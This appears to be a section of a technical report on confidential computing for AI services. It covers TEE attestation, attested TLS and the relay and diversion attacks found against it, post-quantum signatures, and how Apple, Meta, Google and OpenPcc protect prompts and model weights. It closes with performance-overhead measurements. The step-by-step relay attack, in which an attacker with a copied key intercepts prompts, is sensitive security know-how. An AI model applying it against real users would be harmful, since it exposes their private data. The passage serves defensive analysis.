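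These checks assume that a signed report is accurate. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge reports. Researchers have also forged AMD's reports without physical access, as the Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes.

### Tying the report to a connection

A user who sends a prompt needs to know that the machine described in the attestation report is the one that will decrypt the prompt. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a valid TLS identity and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different machines. Engineers therefore combine attestation with TLS and call the result attested TLS.

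An ordinary TLS handshake uses the same Diffie–Hellman exchange as the driver and the GPU. The client sends a random number and $g^x$, the server replies with $g^y$, and both compute the shared secret $g^{xy}$. The server then sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with the matching private key, which shows that it owns the certificate. The two sides use the secret and the messages exchanged to derive handshake keys, which protect the rest of the handshake, and then application keys, which protect the prompt and the answer.

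*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) presented RA-TLS, a design that puts the attestation report inside the certificate because this requires few changes to existing TLS software. The report contains a hash of the certificate's public key, so the client can check that the CVM generated that key. Later designs added a challenge from the client to ensure that the report was new. Because the report arrives during the handshake, engineers call this intra-handshake attestation.

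### Diversion to another machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard that adds a challenge to it. Both replace the usual certificate, which names the server, with attestation evidence that doesn't name it. An attacker who controls the network can exploit this omission.

1. A client opens a connection to server A and sends a challenge.
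2. The attacker redirects the connection to server B, which runs the same software in a genuine TEE.
3. Server B returns a report with the client's challenge and its own public key, and signs the handshake.
4. The client finds the right chip maker, the right measurements, the right challenge and a matching key. It accepts.
5. The client sends its prompt to server B.

If server B is sound, the user may only have lost control over which country the data is in. But if the attacker has broken into server B's TEE, they can read the prompt. Sardar and colleagues write that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could undermine every attested TLS connection that uses these protocols.

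The obvious remedy is to check the server's ordinary identity as well as its attestation report. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds proof of which organisation owns the machine, so the client can insist on an organisation whose premises it considers safe from physical attack.

### Relay through a genuine machine

A second study, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), examines relay attacks, in which the client gets a report from the right machine but shares its encryption keys with the attacker. The researchers started from a version of the protocol that already resisted diversion, so relay is a separate problem from diversion. They tested seven ways to tie a report to a connection, each putting different material in the report's data field. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists the systems that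 use these methods.

| Material in the report | Known use |
|---|---|
| The client's random number from TLS | Meta's AI service, originally |
| A separate attestation challenge | None listed |
| An "early exporter", a value derived from the client's first message | None listed |
| The server's public key | None listed |
| The challenge and the early exporter | None listed |
| The challenge and the public key | Contrast; Cocos AI; a Confidential Computing Consortium project; Meta's updated specification |
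| The challenge, the public key and the early exporter | An earlier draft internet standard |

The researchers modelled each method in ProVerif, a program that assumes the ciphers are sound and searches for any sequence of messages by which an attacker could defeat a protocol. They asked it to prove that, for any report $e$,

$$\text{Client}(e, x) \land \text{Server}(e, y) \Rightarrow x = y.$$

Protection against relay attacks means that if a client accepts report $e$ on a connection with secret $x$, and the genuine server issued $e$ on a connection with secret $y$, then $x$ and $y$ are the same. The researchers tested this for the shared secret, the handshake key and the application key. Protection for the application key is the strongest and implies the other two. Using ProVerif, they found relay attacks on all seven methods.

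The method that uses only the client's random number is the easiest to attack. Because nothing in the report shows which key belongs to the server, an attacker can forward the number to a genuine server, receive a valid report and present it to the client with the attacker's own key.

Adding the server's public key stops this simple version, but not an attacker who has a copy of the matching private key.

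1. The client sends its challenge and $g^x$.
2. The attacker forwards the challenge to the genuine CVM.
3. The CVM puts the challenge and its public key in a report and returns the report in a certificate.
4. The attacker sends the client a different Diffie–Hellman value, $g^z$, together with the genuine certificate, and signs the handshake with the copied private key.
5. The client checks the report, the challenge and the signature. All are valid.
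6. The client and the attacker now share $g^{xz}$, so the attacker can read whatever the client sends.

The attack depends on that copy. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the public record of the flaw in Cocos AI, says an attacker must first extract the key through physical access, a side channel or a similar attack on the processor. Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledge the flaw but stress that their protocol is secure as long as the key stays inside the TEE. The protocol also generates a new key for every connection, so an attacker would have to extract each one almost immediately.

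An attacker may also get the key in other ways. In some systems the key comes from outside the CVM, so another party has a copy. Sardar and colleagues add that the software might generate a predictable key. They cite a flaw that made AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes produce poor random numbers while reporting success. A valid report would not reveal this weakness, because it shows which public key the CVM submitted but not how the CVM generated the private one.

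The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, higher than several hardware attacks. The draft treats this as evidence that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is somewhat misleading because an attacker who wants the private key may first need one of those lower-scored hardware attacks. Physical attacks also tend to get no score because chipmakers exclude them. Still, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack, and that the review did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

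### Fixes and replies

Sardar and colleagues trace the problem to timing. The application key depends on the complete handshake, but the server has to send its report before the handshake ends, so the report cannot contain anything derived from that key. They propose tying the report to the handshake keys by changing the message in which the server signs the handshake. This is an improvement, but the handshake keys do not encrypt the prompt.

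They therefore recommend post-handshake attestation, in which the client requests the report over the finished connection. The CVM puts a value derived from the connection's secrets in the report. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the CVM, with different secrets. The CVM's report matches only the connection between the attacker and the CVM, so the client rejects it, even if the attacker has the server's private key. The client has to wait until the check is complete before sending its data. Long connections need repeated checks anyway, which is another reason to separate attestation from the handshake.

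*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents TLSLatch, which adds session attestation to existing services without changing their applications, TLS libraries or certificates. Its developers tested it on hardware from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon.

Vendors have responded unevenly. The dates below come from the September draft by Sardar and colleagues.

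| Developer | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the attack in February and published an advisory in March; published two more, both critical, in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | Archived the vulnerable project in July |
| Developers of the draft standard | Withdrew one draft in July; a successor still attests during the handshake |
| Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory on relay attacks in July |
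| Privasys | Moved two software libraries to post-handshake attestation in September |
| Meta | Changed its specification to use the challenge and the public key |

The draft counts Contrast and Meta's service as still vulnerable. The status of Cocos AI is less clear, because the description in the public record of its flaw lists version 0.8.2 as vulnerable with no patch, while the record's version list marks 0.8.2 as fixed. One of the August advisories concerns a simpler error, in which the software could accept an AMD report with an empty data field, so that nothing tied the report to any connection.

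*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) is a reply from Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing software. Van Lare correctly argues that the research undermines one protocol design, not the hardware or attestation in general. Anjuna's alternative is to attest each CVM first, give it a shared secret if it passes, and use that secret to set up the connection, so that a relay without the secret would fail. Van Lare also claims that this rules out diversion because an impostor machine could not pass attestation, but a genuine machine in the wrong place, running the same software, would pass unless the customer also checks which machine it is.

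*TEE Anchor* similarly treats proof of a trustworthy owner as a defence that also works against relay attacks, because it assumes that nobody can physically extract keys on that owner's premises. Such proof would not help if the key were predictable or if an attacker used software to attack the processor.

### The signatures underneath

Most current attestation relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which replaces the large numbers of the original Diffie–Hellman exchange with points on a curve. AMD and NVIDIA sign their reports with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, on the P-384 curve. Intel uses ECDSA on the smaller P-256, as Cocos AI does for its TLS keys. AMD's root and intermediate keys use RSA, an older scheme based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The CVM and the GPU agree on their session keys with an elliptic-curve form of Diffie–Hellman.

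A large enough quantum computer could break all of these. Key exchange is already at risk, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted prompts or weights today and decrypt them later if such a computer is built. Recording old attestation reports does not help an attacker in the same way, because a verifier that has sent a new challenge will reject them. But anyone able to break the signature scheme could forge new reports for any chip that uses it.

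NIST, the American standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. They include ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, neither of which relies on factoring or elliptic curves. Major browsers already combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange in TLS, so an attacker has to break both. SPDM has supported the new algorithms since version 1.4, released in 2025, but a GPU and its driver must both implement them first.

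Replacing signatures in hardware is slower. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 for ECDSA on P-384. AMD's report format for SEV-SNP reserves 512 bytes for the signature, so the format would have to change. A firmware update might be able to derive a new kind of signing key from the secret in an existing chip, and the manufacturer would then have to certify that key. But no update can change the first code that checks firmware signatures. If that code accepts only an older scheme, and someone breaks the scheme, an attacker could supply false firmware to the chip.

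## How do working AI services combine encryption and attestation?

Apple, Meta and Google each run an AI service that lets a user's device check the server's attestation before sending a prompt. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp, and Google's Private AI Compute gives mobile devices access to larger Gemini models. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a fourth system, a research prototype with published code that runs on hardware anyone can buy.

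| | Apple | Meta | Google | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own chips; since June 2026 also Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs at Google | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs | AMD SEV-SNP and Google's TPUs | Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 |
| Where the user's encryption ends | An attested server | A CVM | Apparently a front-end server, with a second attested link to the model | The CVM that runs the model |
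| What the device checks | The server's certificate, and its software against a public log | The CVM's measurements against a third-party log | The server's attestation | A signed token, its contents and the server's key |
| What outsiders can inspect | All the compiled software and some source code | Log entries; auditors also saw the code | Little directly; an auditor reviewed selected parts | All the source code |
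| Defence against steering | Relay, anonymous credentials, several servers per request | Relay and anonymous credentials | Relay | Relay, by design |
| Who must be trusted | Apple; for the newer servers also Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Meta's app, AMD and NVIDIA | Google and AMD | Intel and NVIDIA |

TPUs are Google's own AI chips. Apple's original servers protect the whole machine instead of using CVMs. They run a cut-down operating system without remote login or general-purpose logging.

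The newer servers are in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, they combine TDX, NVIDIA's confidential computing and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are Blackwells and already serve Apple's requests. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes this as Apple's first use of outside data centres for PCC. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview and update its security guide later in the year.

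### Where the user's encryption ends

An ordinary web connection often ends at a load balancer, which decrypts requests and passes them on. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* warns that such a machine could log thousands of users' requests during a troubleshooting session. In Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the user's device instead encrypts the request for particular servers, called nodes. Each node keeps its private keys in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, so Apple's load balancers handle only ciphertext.

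Meta gets a similar result with RA-TLS, which puts an attestation report inside a TLS certificate. In Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the phone and the CVM share a temporary key that Meta's other machines do not have. An attacker who extracts a CVM's private key may still be able to relay the connection, as Sardar and colleagues found.

The machine that decrypts the prompt may not be the one that runs the model. Meta's service, reviewed by the security company NCC Group (2025), has a coordinating program and an inference program, both running in CVMs. Google's service has a front end and a separate model server. Apple's nodes can check one another's attestations on behalf of the user's device, according to ConductAtlas's record of changes to Apple's security guide. The device therefore checks the first machine directly and relies on that machine's software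 to check the next.

OpenPcc's client encrypts directly for the CVM that runs the model, after three checks.

1. It verifies the signature on a token from Intel Trust Authority, an Intel service that checks the processor's report and the GPU's report together.
2. It compares the token's contents with a policy. Debugging must be off, the GPU must be of the expected type, and the measurements must match published values.
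3. It computes a hash of the verifier's random number and the server's public key, and compares it with the hash in the processor's report.

The prototype is less strict than its design suggests. Its client accepts a processor even if Intel reports that its firmware is out of date, so a machine with a known flaw could pass. The only measurement listed among the implementation's checks is that of the virtual machine's boot firmware, although the security argument also relies on measurements of the kernel and the application. If the client checks only the firmware measurement, a dishonest provider could use the approved firmware and still run a program that logs prompts.

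### Public logs of software versions

Someone has to decide which measurements a device should accept. For PCC, Apple lists the measurements of every release in a public log, and its devices send data only to nodes whose software is listed.

Logs of this kind usually store their entries in a tree of hashes. The log's operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only the root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the other hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry, about 20 for a log of a million entries. Changing or deleting an entry changes the root, so anyone who kept the old root can detect the change.

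A dishonest operator could still show one user a separate log that lists a malicious release. Outsiders can detect this by comparing the roots that different users receive. Meta has a third party keep its log, so Meta would need that party's help to show a user a separate one.

A log entry contains only a fingerprint of the software, so researchers need the software as well. Apple publishes the compiled software of every production release, along with source code for some security-critical parts and tools for running a simulated node on a Mac. But it gives itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. During that time, devices may send prompts to software that nobody outside Apple has been able to inspect. The log does prevent Apple from secretly removing the release later.

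Researchers also cannot rebuild Apple's software from source and confirm that it matches, because Apple publishes only part of the source code. OpenPcc publishes all of its code and its build instructions so that outsiders can do this.

Meta's log includes the standing instructions given to the language model as well as CVM images, and NCC Group checked its proofs for both. Changing those instructions can change how the model treats a user's messages, even if the program stays the same. Hui (2026), a talk by a Meta engineer in June, listed a virtual research environment among its topics, so Meta may be moving towards tools like Apple's.

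Google is further behind on public inspection. In its technical brief, Google says that an outside auditor validated the design and that it plans deeper independent verification. NCC Group's *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review* (2025) describes that audit, which began with the architecture and then covered selected components, including the front end's source code, the software log, the controls on outgoing connections and the handling of crash reports. The audit is useful evidence, but *OpenPcc* points out that Google has not released the programs, so other researchers cannot repeat the work.

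### Hiding who sent the request

To spy on a particular politician, an attacker who has broken into one server out of thousands would have to steer that politician's requests to that server. Apple tries to prevent this by hiding the user's identity from the machines that route requests.

A relay run by another company receives the request first. It sees the user's IP address but cannot read the request, and it forwards the request without the address. This technique is called Oblivious HTTP, and Meta uses it too.

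Apple also has to check that the request comes from a legitimate user, without learning which one. It does this with a blind signature, which lets Apple sign a credential without seeing it. In the basic version, the device chooses a random credential $m$ and a random number $r$. It sends Apple $m r^e \bmod n$, where $e$ and $n$ form Apple's public key. Apple raises this to the power of its private number $d$:

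$$(m r^e)^d \equiv m^d r \pmod n.$$

The device divides the result by $r$ to get $m^d$, Apple's signature on $m$. When the credential later arrives with a prompt, Apple can verify the signature but cannot link the credential to the device that requested it.

Finally, the device encrypts each request for only a few nodes. If a service had 10,000 nodes and each device chose 20, one compromised node could decrypt about 0.2% of requests. The load balancer suggests the nodes but has no information that identifies the user. Apple says outsiders can statistically audit the load balancer's choices, in case an attacker controls both it and a node.

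An operator can break anonymity by giving one user an encryption key that nobody else receives, because every request encrypted with that key then identifies the user. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reported that Meta could de-anonymise users by changing the keys of either its relay system or its credential service. The auditors rated both problems as medium severity and noted that someone could also target users by region.

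OpenPcc's gateway picks one server for each session, and the client encrypts for that server alone. The design therefore depends on the relay to keep the gateway from targeting a particular person.

### One prompt through Apple's service

A user might ask an iPhone to summarise a letter from a cancer clinic, and the phone might send the task to one of Apple's own nodes.

| Step | Who can read the letter | What others can learn |
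|---|---|---|
| The phone prepares the request | The user and the phone's software | Nothing |
| The load balancer suggests several nodes, and the phone checks their certificates and software | The user and the phone's software | The load balancer learns what kind of model some device needs |
| The phone encrypts the request, encrypts its key for each accepted node, and sends both to the relay | Nobody along the way | The relay learns the phone's IP address, and the request's size and timing |
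| The relay and load balancer forward the request to a node | Nobody along the way | The load balancer sees the type of model and a valid credential |
| The node decrypts the request and runs the model | The node's software, and anyone who has broken into the node | Apple's staff receive a fixed set of measurements |
| The node encrypts the answer, returns it and deletes its data | The user and the phone's software | Machines on the route learn the answer's size and timing |

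The relay's operator and Apple could work together to link the request to an IP address, but they still could not read the letter.

### Who must still be trusted

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys, writes the server software and runs the original data centres. It also writes the phone software that performs the checks. Its certificates therefore give limited reassurance to someone who expects Apple to cheat.

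The design gives better protection against a rogue employee or an outside attacker. Apple's threat model includes sophisticated attackers with physical access to a node, whom Intel and AMD exclude for their server products. Apple takes high-resolution images of each node's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. It inspects the servers again when they arrive, with an outside observer present. Apple also expects that a few attacks may succeed, so it tries to keep attackers from choosing whose data they get.

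Apple has commissioned quarterly reports on how it prepares and protects the nodes. The latest covers the year to April 2026. The auditor expresses no opinion on Apple's AI services, so the reports do not show that the services handle prompts as promised.

Apple relies less on its own keys in Google's data centres. Any component that an attacker could use to extract user data must pass attestation based on at least two independent vendors' roots of trust. If one vendor's key leaked, an attacker would still need to defeat the other vendor's check. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every machine in the fleet, which would make it harder to divert requests to a genuine processor in someone's laboratory.

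Apple treats the host as hostile but, unusually, also inspects and attests the host's firmware and operating system, so that a flaw in TDX does not immediately expose users' data to unknown software. Google Cloud says that it built an open-source version of the host software with Apple for this purpose.

*OpenPcc* objects that Google both operates the service and provides the TPU's root of trust, which is the same objection Trail of Bits made to Apple. The paper's comparison table, however, gives Google full marks for separating the two roles. AMD provides an independent root of trust for the processor, but the TPU also has to handle the prompt unencrypted, so the objection seems right.

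Published software can still contain serious flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a Sentry researcher used Apple's public tools to find a serious flaw in the program that sets up PCC nodes. An attacker could have written files with full administrator rights during start-up and sent the node's telemetry, including data about inference, to another server. Apple paid the researcher $150,000. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) reproduces Apple's notice, which states that the attacker needed a privileged position on the network and lists all releases before the fix as affected. Attestation could not reveal the flaw to users because the program was part of the approved software. Apple's public releases probably made the flaw much easier for an outside researcher to find.

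### What OpenPcc's checks cost

OpenPcc measures the delay its protections add. It compares the full system with the same service with TDX and GPU-CC turned off, running Llama-3 8B, a small language model, on a server with one H100. The tests cover 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests.

The median increase in the time to the first token was 6.73%. The worst case was 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt, which needed so little computation that fixed overhead made up more of the wait. With 64 requests of 1,024 tokens each, the wait rose from 2,700 to 2,722 milliseconds, or less than 1%. After the first token, output slowed by a median of 3.78%.

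Getting a new attestation token took much longer, about 2,032 milliseconds, but many requests can share one. If $n$ requests use the same token, and checking it takes 1.53 milliseconds, the average cost per request is

$$\frac{2{,}032}{n} + 1.53\ \text{ms}.$$

The average overhead is about 22 milliseconds per request if an attestation token is reused for 100 requests, and 3.6 milliseconds if it is reused for 1,000. The gateway keeps each attestation token for five minutes. At the measured speed of 88 text tokens per second, one stream of 128-token answers would use it about 206 times, with an average overhead of about 11 milliseconds per request. Because of this reuse, a client may not learn for several minutes that a server has failed a newer check.

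These results are encouraging for a small model, but the client, gateway and server all ran on one machine. A real service would add internet and relay delays.

### Weights on someone else's machine

The same tools can protect a model from the company that runs it. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic divides the server's software into two parts. Ordinary programs on the host start the TEE and carry encrypted data in and out. A loader inside the TEE obtains the decryption key after attestation, decrypts the weights and runs the model. The loader has no other connection outside the TEE.

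The loader must not contain any of the model owner's secrets, because all the parties can inspect it. It can therefore be a generic program that works with many models and rarely changes, which makes it easier to audit. To check that the program matches its source code, each party builds it independently and compares the result with the published version. This requires a build process that always produces exactly the same file. If that is not possible, the parties can analyse the finished program or use one that a third party has already checked.

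The server that holds the weights' key can go in three places.

| Location of the key server | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | Easy to set up | Someone who takes over the owner's cloud account can change the access policy and decrypt the weights |
| The model owner's own machine | Attackers in the cloud cannot change its policy | The owner has to secure it and write the attestation checks correctly |
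| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected hardware | The key may be lost when the TEE stops, if it has no protected permanent storage |

RAND's condition for SL4 and SL5 effectively requires the last option. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when a server needs to load the weights. Loading is rare, so this would greatly shorten the time in which a thief could request the key.

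The design also allows for accelerators without confidential computing. A CVM can have exclusive access to such a chip, but data travels between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach "is not airtight". Anyone able to record traffic on the PCIe link while the weights load could repeat the Hermes attack.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for companies that want to run a developer's proprietary model in their own data centres. The design uses Confidential Containers, open-source software that puts each group of containers in its own small CVM. Companies can still manage the containers with Kubernetes. The CVM itself downloads and unpacks the encrypted software and model, so the host never has readable copies. A key broker releases the model's decryption key after the CVM passes attestation.

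The architecture does not cover network traffic between applications, which have to encrypt it themselves. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, which may be a bigger gap for the model's owner because in this arrangement the customer owns the building and can keep the servers for years. The architecture should stop the customer's administrators from copying the weights with software, but it is not designed to stop a customer who attaches equipment to the memory bus.

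### Which developers use it in production

Apple, Meta and Google already offer services that use attested hardware, and all three present it mainly as protection for users' data. Apple also runs models on Google Cloud, which puts their weights on another company's machines. Google's administrators should be unable to read the weights, but Google helped build those models, so keeping them secret from Google may not have been a priority.

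Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a reference design, but this does not show that Anthropic runs Claude this way. *OpenPcc* describes the design as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy. NVIDIA's architecture is also a blueprint for customers and model developers to adopt.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes another early-stage project, in which the software company is working with the open-source project Tinfoil on encrypted packages for model weights. Both the model's developer and the users would first check the server's attestation. Red Hat says the work is not part of a supported product. It names Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as a service that already offers this kind of protection for proprietary models.

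## What does the protection cost, and can less be protected?

Confidential computing slows a language model down because the CVM has to encrypt the data and commands it sends to the GPU, and GPUs have to encrypt what they send each other. A well-tuned server loses a few per cent of its throughput, but one running a standard version of popular serving software can lose more than a third.

Asad and Grunseid made the most detailed measurements, on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing services and benefits if the overhead looks low. But they published their raw figures, including some unflattering ones, so readers can check the arithmetic.

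They ran each test with TDX and GPU-CC on and again with both off, using the same GPUs and disks. Both runs used a virtual machine, so the results exclude the overhead of virtualisation. They restarted the machine between runs because GPUs sometimes stayed in a slow state after a test. One early run without a restart showed a 16% loss for a workload that really loses 2%. They did not measure start-up, attestation or traffic between servers.

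| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% of output |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% of output |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% of output |
| One GPU, standard software | 34–39% of output |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% more time per step |

### A fixed cost for every command

In confidential mode, each command that launches a computation on the GPU goes through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Waiting for the GPU to finish took no extra time.

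Their synthetic 36-layer model has five matrix multiplications per layer and one more at the end, so each step takes 181 commands. In one setup, the processor sent every command separately. In the other, the software recorded the whole step beforehand as a CUDA graph, which the processor can launch with a single command.

| How the processor sends the commands | Unprotected step | Protected step | Ratio |
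|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.40 |
| As one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The paper rounds the first ratio to 2.41. Using the graph removes almost all of the penalty, so the slowdown can't be in the GPU's arithmetic.

The explanation offered is that the penalty equals the number of commands times 12 microseconds. For the synthetic model, this gives

$$181 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2{,}170\ \mu\text{s},$$

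but the measured gap is 3,714 microseconds, or about 20.5 per command. Asad and Grunseid do not reconcile the two figures. They do call 12 microseconds a floor, and report that the cost rose to about 31 microseconds per command when a CVM had all eight GPUs. The cost of a command evidently varies with the set-up, so the formula is better for a rough estimate than for a prediction.

It fits a real program better. vLLM, a widely used serving program, produced 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it when running a model with 9 billion weights for eight requests at once, so each step took about 2.3 milliseconds longer. vLLM records its commands in pieces, with a break at every attention layer, and still sends about 185 per step. At 12 microseconds each, they account for 2.2 of the 2.3 milliseconds. The encryption itself took only 0.5% of the processor's time.

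This result also shows why percentages from different studies can be hard to compare. The paper's figure is the 50% increase in time per step, but the same slowdown cut the server's output by 33%.

The fixed overhead matters less on a busy server, because a step that serves 100 requests instead of eight requires more computation but about the same number of commands.

### Why standard software loses a third

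Serving programs usually copy each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the staging buffer and the program must wait for it, which leaves the GPU idle.

Asad and Grunseid measured this with the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, running the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Output fell by 34.4% with 16 simultaneous requests and by 38.9% with 64. With 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

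The fix is to move the copying to a separate thread so the rest of the program can continue. This cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed. In a broader test on Qwen2.5-72B, the loss stayed below 1% as simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 32. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst 6.5%. Qwen2.5-72B has nine times as many weights as Qwen3-8B, so each step takes longer and a fixed delay would have mattered less even without the fix.

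In June 2026 this change was not yet standard in the main serving programs. An operator who turns on confidential mode without checking for the change may conclude that the hardware is much slower than it is.

### A cost for every byte between GPUs

Better software can remove most of the overhead of commands, but encryption between GPUs still uses some of NVLink's capacity. Asad and Grunseid measured the difference on four B200s.

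| Operation | Unprotected | Protected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading another GPU's memory with the copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12.0% |
| Writing to it with the GPU's computing cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18.3% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 15.7% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 12.8% |

The paper reports a 10% loss for both of the last two rows, but the speeds it lists give the higher losses shown here. Very small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. This delay affects mixture-of-experts models most because they constantly send small batches of activations to experts on other GPUs.

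Confidential mode also blocks multicast by the NVLink switches. One fast routine, which combines an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it, depended on multicast. Asad and Grunseid switched it to a version without multicast but did not measure the slowdown separately.

The effect on users depends mostly on answer length. When the model processes a prompt, the GPUs exchange activations for all the prompt's tokens together and have to wait for the link. Generating the answer requires them to exchange only one token's activations per request at each step, and most of the delay from this exchange overlaps with reading the weights from memory. With eight GPUs, 1,024-token prompts and 32 simultaneous requests, the performance loss fell steadily as answers got longer.

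| Length of answer | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

The headline loss of about 3% is for 2,048-token answers. It comes from two sessions of five repeats each, which gave 2.8% and 3.6%. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so the 1.1% in the table was probably low by chance. A service that sorts emails or answers in a sentence produces shorter outputs, so its loss is likely to be closer to the figures at the top of the table.

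Operators can reduce the loss by spreading a model over fewer GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 1.5% on four GPUs and produced 94% as many tokens as on eight. The loss also depends on how operators divide the model. When pairs of GPUs shared the attention calculation, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. When each GPU did its own attention calculation, the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. The second test used a different model and twice as many GPUs, so the comparison is loose, but the direction makes sense because shared attention produces more traffic as prompts get longer.

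Protection slows training more because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data throughout. A step took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion weights and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. With 8-bit numbers, the first model's steps took 24% longer, well above the 10 to 13% that Asad and Grunseid give as their headline figure. They explain that 8-bit numbers speed up the arithmetic but not the data exchange, which therefore takes up a larger share of each step. On their machine, 8-bit numbers made training slightly slower even without protection, so there was little reason to use them.

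Loading a model also takes longer with protection. Encrypted PCIe transfers ran at about 10 GB per second in most of their tests, but at 3.5 in one comparison, against 51.6 without protection. They do not explain the discrepancy. A 140 GB model would load in 2.7 seconds without protection, 14 seconds at the higher encrypted speed, and 40 at the lower. Adding processor threads doesn't help, because only about one core at a time encrypts data for each GPU.

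Protection takes up only 700 MB of each GPU's 183 GB of memory, and the GPUs use slightly less power because they spend more time waiting.

### What other tests found

NVIDIA reports that confidential inference on its B300 GPUs reaches "up to 98%" of unprotected performance. The 14 results it published range from 92.5% to 99% and average about 96%. Like Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA used driver 595 and added fixes to SGLang, so the two sets of results corroborate each other only for tuned software. NVIDIA also left off symmetric memory, an option that can speed up communication between GPUs. This may have slowed the unprotected system, which would make the slowdown from protection look smaller.

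Researchers at ETH Zurich, with support from Intel, tested processors and a GPU in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a rented H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They work for Anonym, which is part of Mozilla, a browser developer that does not make chips.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
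| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One Intel processor with TDX, no GPU | Llama 2 7B | 5.5–10.7% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Two Intel processors with TDX, no GPU | Llama 2 | 12.1–23.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the protected speed. The table divides by the unprotected speed, as the other studies do. Their losses are still clearly larger than those in the other GPU results. They did not trace the cause or mention the fix for copying tokens. The software probably accounts for much of the gap.

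They also show that a moderate loss can produce a very long wait. With 32 simultaneous requests to the larger model, the protected server had reached its limit, while the unprotected one still had capacity. The median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds on the protected server and 2.9 seconds on the unprotected one. They advise operators to reserve 15 to 25% more capacity at first and then test with their own traffic.

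A small model does not always need a GPU. The ETH researchers estimated that an H100 in confidential mode cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX when handling few requests at once. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests, or sooner with long prompts. Performance also suffers when a model is too big for one CPU's memory, because the link between two CPUs encrypts all traffic and TDX ignored instructions about which CPU's memory to use.

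### Shielding only part of a model

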